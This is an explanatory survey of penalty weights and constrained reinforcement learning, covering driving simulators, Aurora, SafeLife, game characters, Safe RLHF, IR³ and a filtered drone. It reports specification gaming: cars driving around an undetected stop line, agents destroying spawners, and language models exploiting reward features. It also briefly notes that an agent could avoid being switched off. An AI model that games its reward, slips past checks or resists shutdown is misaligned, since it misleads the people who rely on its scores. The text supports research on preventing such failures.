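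The size of the penalty matters more when caution does reduce progress. Suppose a car halfway along its route is waiting at a junction for a gap that may never come. If it waits forever, it keeps its 50 points. If it pulls out with a crash risk of q and otherwise finishes the route, its expected score is 100 − 51q, which is more than 50 for any risk below 98%.

Jaeger and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator that runs 15-second scenes based on recorded traffic. A car could complete its route before the scene ended and then had no remaining reward to lose by crashing. Agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers fixed this without raising the crash penalty, by awarding up to 60 of the 100 points for getting through the scene without a crash or other serious failure. A car that stands still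 throughout now earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway earns about 50, so the reward no longer favours crashing.

Raising a penalty also does not deter behaviour that the simulator fails to detect. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected from one trained policy, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line, so it incurred no penalty.

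## Fixed penalties with and without a workable range: network traffic and SafeLife

A crash penalty can be too low to make a self-driving car drive safely, or so high that the car stays parked. Whether any penalty avoids both failures depends on the task. When researchers tried a range of fixed penalties on a program that controls internet traffic, they found one that nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour while reducing the agent's reward only slightly. In similar searches in the grid game SafeLife, researchers found no penalty that made agents both useful and safe.

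### Aurora: a penalty that worked

Computers that share an internet link have to choose how fast to send data. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast causes data to arrive late or get lost. Aurora, a reinforcement learning agent from 2019, controls the rate for one sender. At each step, it raises, lowers or keeps the rate based on recent delays and losses. Its developers asked whether they could train it to coexist with other senders.

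Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to stop Aurora from repeatedly raising its rate at other senders' expense. They wrote the restriction as a scenario, a short program that describes one desired or forbidden behaviour and runs alongside training. After two consecutive increases, this scenario marks a third as forbidden until the agent lowers its rate or keeps it steady.

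The agent can still take the forbidden action, but the scenario overrides its reward. If R is the normal reward for a step, a forbidden action earns

αR − Δ

and any other action earns R. The researchers set α to 0, which removed the normal reward and left only the penalty, so a forbidden increase earned −4.5 however well it served the network. (They print Δ itself as −4.5, but the formula needs a positive number to produce a penalty.) This combines exclusion with a penalty, applied to a single step instead of a whole attempt.

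They found the value by trial. Settings between −2 and 0 were too weak to make the agent follow the rule, while settings of −10 or lower disrupted how it learned the main task. The weak range includes 0, which cancels the step's reward but subtracts nothing more. If α was 0 throughout the search, then excluding the step's reward was not enough to make the agent follow the rule.

This may be because a higher sending rate can keep adding reward after the forbidden step. Suppose an ordinary step earns 1, and a third increase in a row adds 0.2 to each of the next 15 steps, or 3 in total. If the forbidden step earns 0, the agent loses 1 but gains 3, so breaking the rule still leaves it 2 better off. With these numbers, the break-even point is a reward of −2 for the forbidden step. At −4.5, breaking the rule leaves the agent 2.5 worse off.

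Without the scenario, the agent raised its rate three or more times in a row about 35 to 45 times in each 400-step attempt, a violation rate of 9–11%. With the scenario, the violation rate fell to 0.34%, or one or two violations per attempt. Both agents reached a similar reward. The main drawback was longer training, since the agent with the scenario took about 40,000 rounds to reach that level and the other took about 3,000.

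An agent can follow the rule without giving up much speed, because it only has to hold its rate steady for one step after every second increase. An agent that did this could still take most of the link, so the result is little evidence of whether it shares the link fairly. Yerushalmi and colleagues measured the agent's reward and its violations, but not how much capacity other senders received. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to several constraints.

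### Follow-up studies

Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, labelled examples of good and bad actions instead of writing the rule down as a scenario. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to recognise the bad ones. When the tree flagged an action during the agent's training, they multiplied a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1, or divided a negative reward by it. With a multiplier of 0.1, a reward of 5 becomes 0.5 and a reward of −5 becomes −50.

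In Aurora, they targeted the opposite mistake, slowing down when the network was almost clear. They tried multipliers as low as 0.01 and cut the behaviour by about 60% without losing reward. In a traffic-light simulation, they reduced green lights for empty lanes beside jammed ones by 89%, and the reward rose. In the video game Snake, they cut needless turns away from food by 93% but lost about 1.5% of the reward. The unwanted actions mostly hindered the task anyway, which probably explains why such a wide range of settings worked.

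Some of the Aurora researchers then trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) wrote scenarios against three wasteful behaviours: turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees, and turning when the way to the target was clear. With fixed penalties, each new rule can force the designer to readjust the other penalties. They therefore used a constrained method, in which the designer sets a limit on violations and training adjusts the penalty weights automatically. The adjustment began only once the robot succeeded in more than 60% of recent attempts, so that the penalties would not dominate before it had learned the task.

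The robot's success rate rose from about 87% to 95%. Violations of the three rules, which had averaged about 13, 3 and 17 per attempt, almost disappeared. In a comparison using a fixed penalty of 0.05, robots broke the back-and-forth rule more often.

Corsi and colleagues also used software that searches every possible input to a trained network for one that makes it break a rule. They checked 60 networks trained with the rules. The software found that 22 could still turn back and forth in some situation and 9 could still turn when the way was clear. It found no network that would turn more than 180 degrees, but it ran out of time on 19 networks. So an agent with a violation rate near zero in ordinary tests can still break the rule in some situations.

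### How SafeLife measures a side effect

The Aurora researchers knew which action they wanted to prevent, but designers often cannot list everything an agent might damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test for that situation, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and otherwise dies, while a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three.

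These rules make patterns fragile. A square block of four living cells is stable because each cell has three living neighbours. If an agent adds a fifth cell against one side, two of the original cells then have four living neighbours each and die at the next step.

The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each new living cell in a marked blue square, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. Green patterns do not affect the reward but often lie in the way. Some boards contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

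To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the final board with a copy of the starting board that runs for the same number of steps without the agent. Since patterns can keep moving, they average each board over 1,000 further states. They then calculate the earth-mover distance between the two averages, which is the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.20, moving it ten squares counts as 0.96, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. The side-effect score is this distance divided by the largest possible disturbance, and an agent that disturbs nothing green scores 0.

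SafeLife training used a simpler penalty than the test measure. The agent loses λ when a cell changes from its starting state and gets λ back when the cell returns to it. Goal squares are exempt. The penalty avoids simulating a second board, and it doesn't single out green cells, because an agent trained on the test measure might learn only to pass the test. However, the agent is also penalised for changes that would have happened without it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also separates the training penalty from the final measure, but uses the penalty to train a separate safety agent intended to work across tasks.

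### Three tasks without a good setting

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a report from a company that makes tools for tracking machine learning experiments, describes agents trained with many different penalty weights. It combines performance, speed and safety in one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps earns no reward and causes no side effects, so it scores 0. A side-effect score of 0.1 subtracts 20 points, more than a quarter of the points the agent gets for the maximum reward.

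The removal task was the easiest, and agents generally had positive scores. While λ was small, its value made little difference to performance or safety. Once λ passed about 0.35, performance fell sharply and safety also got worse. Side effects dropped to near zero only at higher values, where the agents no longer did the task.

In the creation task, agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Every agent in the sweep had a combined score below zero, so an agent that stood still would have scored higher.

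In the navigation task, the agent only had to reach an exit, with no patterns to build or remove. The exit lay past a region of fragile green patterns and a region of robust yellow ones. If the agent walked through the yellow region, new random cells soon erased any sign of the disturbance. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to prefer the yellow region. Changing the discount factor made little difference.

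The original 2019 results show a similar problem. The next table applies the score formula to Wainwright and Eckersley's averages for boards with spawners, counting only green side effects. Their λ is on a different scale from the one in the sweep.

| Task | λ | Share of task done | Green side effects | Yellow side effects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 | −15 |
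| Creation | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −15 |
| Creation | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | −24 |
| Creation | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | −12 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 23 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 7 |
| Removal | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Removal | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −1 |

Every creation agent again scored below zero, and the best removal agent was the one with no penalty. In removal, a penalty weight of 0.5 also raised yellow side effects from 0.09, about the level expected from chance, to 0.91. Each new yellow cell was a change from the starting board, so the penalty gave the agents a reason to destroy the cells and the spawners that produced them. The average attempt grew from 131 steps to 988.

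The penalty worked better on boards without spawners. In the removal task, a weight of 1 reduced green side effects from 0.27 to 0.19, while the share of the task completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. Wainwright and Eckersley considered this a good compromise but still called the safety performance quite poor. In the navigation task, a weight of just 0.1 reduced the share of attempts that reached the exit from 64% to 6.7%, without reducing damage to green patterns.

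### When a workable range exists

A penalty above break-even, (A − B)/(a − b), is not always enough. Here A and a are the points and disturbances of a careless way of doing the task, and B and b are those of a careful way. The careful way must also beat doing nothing, which earns 0 and disturbs nothing, so λ must be below B/b. Some value of λ satisfies both conditions only if

B/b > A/a.

The careful way must therefore earn more per disturbance than the careless way.

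If carelessness earns 10 points with 10 disturbances and care earns 8 with 2, any penalty λ per disturbance between 0.25 and 4 makes care the best choice. If care earns 7 points and still causes 8 disturbances, no penalty makes it the best choice. The careless policy is best until λ reaches 1, and above that the agent does best by doing nothing. A designer who raises the penalty gradually will see the agent keep causing damage and then abruptly stop working, much as in the removal task.

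In Aurora, a compliant policy can avoid every violation, so b is 0 and the calculation sets no upper limit on the penalty. The failure at −10 probably arose during training, when the agent had not yet learned the rule and kept incurring large penalties that obscured the reward for its main task.

Training must also be able to find a careful policy. After two increases in a row, an agent choosing at random among Aurora's three actions will choose something other than a third increase two times out of three, so it often encounters compliant behaviour. A SafeLife agent may need a long run of correct moves to build a pattern without touching neighbouring ones, and one mistake can start a chain of changes. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the damage to mistakes by imperfectly trained agents, but more of it to rewards that favoured the damaging route.

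Finally, the agent needs information that distinguishes safe from unsafe behaviour. Aurora's inputs cover several recent steps, which gives it some evidence of whether it has just raised its rate. In SafeLife navigation, stepping into a green or a yellow pattern has similar immediate effects, and the difference appears only later, when the yellow pattern recovers. Penalising every change from the starting board doesn't teach the agent this difference, because yellow cells keep changing even if it stays away. Raising λ increases all of these penalties, including those for harmless changes.

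### Penalising lost options

A designer can instead change what the penalty measures. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalising an agent for making other situations harder to reach. In one example, an agent breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path. The agent can then never reach a situation in which the vase is intact. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is penalised too, but the agent will still do it if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

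They first define the reachability R(x; s) of a state s from a state x. If the agent needs N steps to get there, reachability is γᴺ, averaged over chance under the best policy for reaching s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state with a baseline state:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

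The sum runs over all |S| possible states, and the agent loses β times d, where β is the penalty weight. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. Then d is 0.4 if pushing a box into a corner makes four of them unreachable, and 0.1 if pushing it sideways makes only one unreachable. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with the relative reachability penalty avoided doing so.

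The choice of baseline also affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with events it did not cause. In one test, the agent took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the agent may reverse what it was rewarded for doing. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt did so, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to fall. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems in these tests, provided that the comparison also included delayed effects.

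These grids were small, and the researchers chose β separately for each test by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300. The exact method compares every pair of states, which is impractical on a SafeLife board.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachability with the ability to achieve a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could still earn on that goal after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing, the new reward is

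R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose waiting leaves the agent able to earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, while an action changes these to 4 and 7. The total change is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the penalty is about 0.44λ. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve.

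In these tests, the designer knew one limit on λ in advance. Reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the attempt, which reduced every auxiliary return to zero. The fraction in the formula then equalled 1, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious setting and lowering λ until the agent does useful work. In one test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

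### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted the method to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although it was not designed to track green patterns. The agent learned how to earn this reward before training on the main task. The penalty was λ times the average change in auxiliary return, without the scaling term, and λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

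On creation boards with spawners, compared with an agent trained without a penalty, the new agent earned 111% of the reward, caused 39% of the side effects and took 67% as long to finish. An agent penalised for changes from the starting board usually earned nothing on the same task. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty also acted as reward shaping and helped the agent learn, which would explain the higher reward.

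The results on other boards were weaker. In a simple removal task, attainable utility preservation eliminated only about a quarter of the side effects, and the starting-board penalty did much better on safety but earned less reward. On crowded creation boards without spawners, attainable utility preservation reduced side effects to 63% of the unpenalised level but lowered the reward. The researchers tested each agent on the same small set of boards it had trained on, usually eight, and side effects tended to rise when agents trained on more boards. Wainwright and Eckersley had used 100 separate test boards, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

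The weight still had to fall within a range. When Turner and colleagues raised its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 on simple creation boards, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They did not test navigation, so their results do not show whether the method can teach an agent to choose robust patterns over fragile ones. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety. They instead adjust λ during use according to how often harm occurs.

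## Setting a permitted rate: characters in video games

The SafeLife researchers had to search for a penalty weight because nobody could say in advance how many points to deduct for a disturbed cell. Designers often find it easier to say what rate of an outcome they would accept. For example, a game designer may want a character to stay out of lava 99% of the time without knowing how many points to deduct for a step in lava. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer set such rates and used the training procedure to find the weights. Roy and Girgis developed the method for computer-controlled characters while they were interns at La Forge, a research lab of the games company Ubisoft.

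### Searching for fixed weights

In the main test, a character has to reach a goal in a small arena. It must also look at a marker 90% of the time, avoid lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a small shaping reward guides the character towards it.

Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties. For each requirement, they chose seven weights between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward, and they trained a separate agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also did well at the task, since looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal. Avoiding lava interferes much more, and when they added that requirement, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that complied and performed well. When they also added the energy requirement, none of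 the 343 combinations did.

Each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, so five requirements would take 16,807 training runs. The 343 runs took about a billion training steps in total, even though each agent trained for only 3 million. Longer runs or a finer grid might have found a good setting, but either would have needed even more computation.

### Limits in place of weights

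Researchers describe an ordinary reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs and a limit for each. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return among those that respect every limit:

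maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every cost k.

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected return, J_k(π) is the expected total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on that cost.

In the earlier example, breaking the rule earned 10, complying earned 8 and doing nothing earned 0. Suppose the designer now permits violations in 5% of attempts. The best policy breaks the rule in exactly 5% of attempts and complies in the rest, which earns

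0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.1.

This policy has to choose at random, because if it always did the same thing in the same situation, it would break the rule in every attempt or in none. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained one might not.

A fixed penalty cannot make the agent prefer this mixed policy to all others. Even at the break-even penalty of 2, every mixture earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer a violation rate of 5% to one of 50%.

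### Adjusting the weights during training

The Lagrangian method, which Corsi and colleagues also used for their wheeled robot, deals with this by changing the penalty weights as training proceeds. It combines the return and the costs in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k).

Each weight λ_k is a Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the weights that make it as small as possible, by repeating three steps:

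1. Train the policy on the task reward minus each cost multiplied by its current weight.
2. Run the policy and measure each cost.
3. Raise the weight of any cost that exceeds its limit, and lower the weight of any cost that is below its limit, stopping at zero.

In its simplest form, the third step is

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose η is 2, the limit is 5% and the weight starts at 0. An agent that breaks the rule in 85% of attempts exceeds the limit by 0.80, so the weight rises to 1.6, but breaking the rule is still the better choice. If the violation rate stays at 85%, the next update raises the weight to 3.2, and the agent now does best by complying. Once the agent stops breaking the rule, the weight falls by only 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per update, so it takes 12 updates to return to 2. A strict limit can therefore leave the agent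 more cautious than the designer asked for while the weight comes down.

The weight can settle only at 2, the break-even penalty, because it rises when violations are too frequent, as they are below 2, and falls when they are too rare, as they are above 2. At 2, the weight also measures how much return the agent would gain from a looser limit: each additional percentage point of permitted violations would raise the return by 0.02.

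When the gain from breaking the rule varies, the best policy uses its permitted violations where they gain the most. In the earlier case, the gains were 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6 points, each in a quarter of situations. With a limit of 5%, the weight settles at 6 and the agent breaks the rule in one-fifth of the 6-point situations and nowhere else. This adds 0.3 points to the average return, compared with about 0.14 if the agent spread its violations evenly across all situations.

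The measured cost has to reflect the current policy. Roy and colleagues adjusted the weights once every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. In early trials, frequent adjustments based on large samples of older behaviour made the weights overshoot.

### Turning a limit into a frequency

A limit is easy to set only if the designer knows what the cost measures. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with simulated robots in which the researchers first had to train agents without constraints to find out what costs were typical.

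They solve this with yes/no costs. Each cost is 1 on steps where a given behaviour occurs and 0 on all others, so its average is the share of steps with that behaviour. If a character spends 30 of 2,000 steps in lava, the average is 1.5%, which is above a limit of 1%. The designer can choose the limit without a trial run because it is always a number between 0 and 1.

Yes/no costs also make it easy to require a behaviour rather than limit it. A designer who wants a character to look at a marker at least 90% of the time can limit looking elsewhere to 10% of steps. Turning a penalty into a bonus instead could give the agent a reason to prolong its attempts.

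### Five limits at once

The weight on a limit can grow very large if the agent takes a long time to meet it. Roy and colleagues tested this with an impossible rule that a character must never touch the ground. The weight kept growing, the estimates of future return became wildly inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced the rule with a feasible one.

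They prevented this by normalising the weights, so that the weight on the task reward and the weights on the costs always add up to 1. Each cost has an underlying number z_k that training raises or lowers, and its weight is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(a₀) + Σ exp(z_j)],

where a₀ belongs to the task reward. A single cost can still dominate training, but the total can no longer grow without limit.

However, normalisation can leave the task with almost no weight. If a₀ is 0 and five costs have each reached z = 3, the task reward's weight is 1/(1 + 5 × 20.1), or about 1% of the total. Roy and colleagues saw something similar in the arena when they imposed five limits together. They kept the limits on looking away, lava and low energy, and added limits of 1% on speeding and 40% on time off the ground. Agents had learned the task with each limit separately, but with all five they met the limits and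 did not learn to reach the goal, much like the cars that stayed parked.

The remedy was to treat success as another requirement, to be met in at least 99% of attempts. The weight on success rises while the agent keeps failing, so the agent can break the other limits while it learns the task and then reduce its violations. In another version, the task reward receives its own weight or the weight on success, whichever is larger. The agent then also gets a strong signal from the small rewards for approaching the goal, which matters if it rarely gets there.

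| Training in the arena | Behaviour limits | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | None met | Learned very quickly |
| Five limits | Met | Not learned |
| Five limits and 99% success | Met | Learned |
| Same, with the success weight also applied to the task reward | Met | Learned much faster |

Each result is an average over five runs of 10 million steps. Together, the five runs took about a twentieth as many steps as the failed search over 343 fixed settings, even though they included two more requirements.

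The last version also worked on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and pads that throw the character into the air. For this map, Roy and colleagues set four behaviour limits, including 0.1% for lava, and lowered the required success rate to 80%. Training took up to 50 million steps. The designer still has to choose a success rate compatible with the other limits, because no choice of weights can satisfy contradictory requirements.

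### What an average leaves open

A limit on an average does not limit any single attempt. If attempts last 200 steps, a character can meet a 1% limit on steps in lava by spending two steps there in every attempt, or by standing there for one whole attempt in every hundred. A player who saw that attempt would probably think the character was broken.

If costs can be negative, good attempts can also cancel out bad ones. Nine attempts with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. Yes/no costs prevent this because an attempt can't score below 0, but a brief touch and a disaster then count as the same violation if each lasts one step.

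Researchers who train language models met this problem when they adopted the Lagrangian method. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of chatbot answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. They wanted every answer to be harmless, with a cost of at most 0, but could not guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added a constant to make the limit stricter.

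Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the answers more helpful. Each round used new data, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the adjustable weight was only one reason for the improvement. A separate comparison used seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable weight, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

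### Testing the limit after training

A policy that appears to meet its limit in training may exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a margin for error and a final test. During training, they limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then run the model on prompts they have set aside and calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

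upper bound = average + t × standard deviation / √m,

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on the required confidence. The procedure returns the model only if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it has found no solution.

Suppose 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 3 and the designer wants 90% confidence, for which t is about 1.28. The margin is then 0.06, so a model with an average cost of −0.10 passes a limit of 0, while one with an average of −0.05 fails.

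In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would have been about 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also compared the two methods once at each of five limits. Both methods produced compliant models at 0, −4 and −7, but only their own did so at the stricter limits of −9 and −12.

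Their guarantee still concerns an average. It assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test and that the cost model measures harm correctly. Some later methods try to control more than the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD places a condition on the whole distribution of costs. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a limit for each example in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. A model trained with average limits was more likely to refuse unsafe prompts than one trained with a fixed penalty, but its probability of refusal varied more from prompt to prompt.

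### Permitted rates in group-relative training

Group-relative training can make the Lagrangian method ineffective. Dividing by the group's spread can cancel out a change in the penalty weight, as in the earlier example of three violations and one compliant success. The method would then keep raising the weight in response to violations, with no effect.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by standardising rewards and costs separately before applying the weights. In the same example, the task rewards of 10, 10, 10 and 8 become +0.58 for each violation and −1.73 for the compliant attempt. The yes/no costs of 1, 1, 1 and 0 become the same four numbers. Subtracting λ times the standardised cost gives the compliant attempt an advantage of 1.73 × (λ − 1). This is 3.46 for a weight of 3 and about 50 for a weight of 30, so raising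 the weight now strengthens the update.

The break-even weight in this group has fallen from 2 to 1. It would be 1 whether breaking the rule gained 0.5 points or 6, because standardising removes the size of the gain. The agent therefore has less reason to save its permitted violations for the situations where they gain the most. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective, but they found that it made training more stable. Their agents kept closer to the limits without losing task performance in a grid world with limits of 1% on lava and low battery, in a driving benchmark and in maths problems. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots.

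Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about text and images, with a 10% limit each on helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. When Han combined the rewards and costs before standardising, the weight on harmful help rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. The model still gave harmful help on 10.2% of new adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training without limits. Standardising the rewards and costs separately reduced the rate to 7.6%.

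The remaining problem was that the program scoring the answers reported a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%. If a scorer overstates a rate by b, the Lagrangian method steers the true rate towards the limit minus b. With a limit of 10% and an error of 16 percentage points, that target was −6%, which no model can reach. So the weight on refusals kept rising even though the model seldom refused, and this worked against the limit on harmful help. Han corrected the scores with about 200 labelled answers per question, which reduced the error to around 1 point. Harmful help then fell to 4.8%. Refusals of harmless requests were 4% on a test of 100 prompts, up from 1.3% with ordinary training but well within the limit.

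Even with an accurate scorer, a limit set on the training prompts may not hold on others. With a well-calibrated scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on the new adversarial prompts. Each stricter limit produced a safer model, but the model trained with the 5% limit exceeded it.

### Limiting reward hacking itself

Designers can also set a limit on reward hacking if they can estimate how much of a reward comes from it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward. They compare its answers with those of the model before that training and reconstruct a reward that explains the difference. A second program splits this reward into thousands of features, such as wordiness or stock refusal phrases. The features that contribute unusually heavily to the reward on known examples of hacking make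 up the hacking component, and the rest are the clean component.

One repair method trains the model to increase the clean component while limiting the average hacking component, usually to 10–20% of its original level. It uses a Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty weight. In a test where the researchers knew the true quality of the answers, the gap between the reward and the true quality fell from 1.86 to 0.45. In another test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 90.9%.

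A fixed penalty on the hacking component gave almost the same results, with a gap of 0.41 and 8.2% of harmless requests refused. With the limit, though, nobody had to tune the weight. Both approaches need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so they are of little use against hacking that nobody has noticed. The limit also applies to an estimate, and a model could still exploit features that the estimate leaves out.

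### A cap on every attempt

In one small task, a limit can give a guarantee for each attempt. Any piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor in Osei's cleaning task ends up in the bin, under a rug or still in the agent's possession when time runs out. Osei counts a cost of 1 for each of the last two outcomes, which gives an exact equation for every attempt:

pieces no longer detected = pieces delivered + cost.

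Both trained agents fit it. The agent without a penalty gives 2 = 0 + 2, and the agent with a penalty gives 3 = 2 + 1.

If something prevents the cost from ever exceeding K, it follows that

pieces delivered ≥ pieces no longer detected − K.

With a cap of 1, if three pieces disappear during an attempt, the agent must have delivered at least two. A designer could enforce a cap of K by blocking the rug action once the agent has covered K − 1 pieces. The agent can carry only one piece at a time, so the total cost stays at K or less. Osei proved this bound but did not train an agent under a cap.

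The cap limits how far the sensor can mislead the designer, but it does not make the agent clean, since an agent that stands still satisfies the cap and delivers nothing. The equation holds only if the cost covers every way to fool the sensor. If the agent could push dirt out of the sensor's view, for example, a piece would disappear without being delivered or adding to the cost, and the bound would no longer hold.

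## Blocking actions and ending attempts: robots

Blocking the rug action in Osei's cleaning task would keep the agent within its cap, however much reward another rug offered. A penalty would not guarantee this. Suppose a robot loses 50 points for knocking over a vase, but can then trigger a sensor fault behind it worth 10 points each time. After six triggers, the robot is 10 points ahead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that blocking an action can work better than a large negative reward, because larger rewards later can make up for the penalty. The argument concerns outcomes that an agent must avoid altogether, such as a robot injuring someone nearby or a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient.

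### Training a drone through a safety filter

A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motors. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested the effect of using the filter during training as well as after it. Their agent flew a small simulated drone in a figure of eight, with limits on its position, speed and tilt. The filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, and accepted a command only if the drone could still stay within its limits afterwards.

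They combined three changes to training. The filter corrected the agent's commands, every attempt began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe, and the agent paid for each correction:

reward = task reward − α × (size of the correction)²

The comparison agents had no filter and received a fixed penalty for every step outside the limits. Penalties above 1 stopped these agents from learning the task. A perfect flight earned 250, and the returns below leave out all penalties.

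| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty 0 | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty 0.01 | 78.0% | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, penalty 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
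| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. A few remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a command. In tests, no agent broke a limit with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, though less often at higher values of α.

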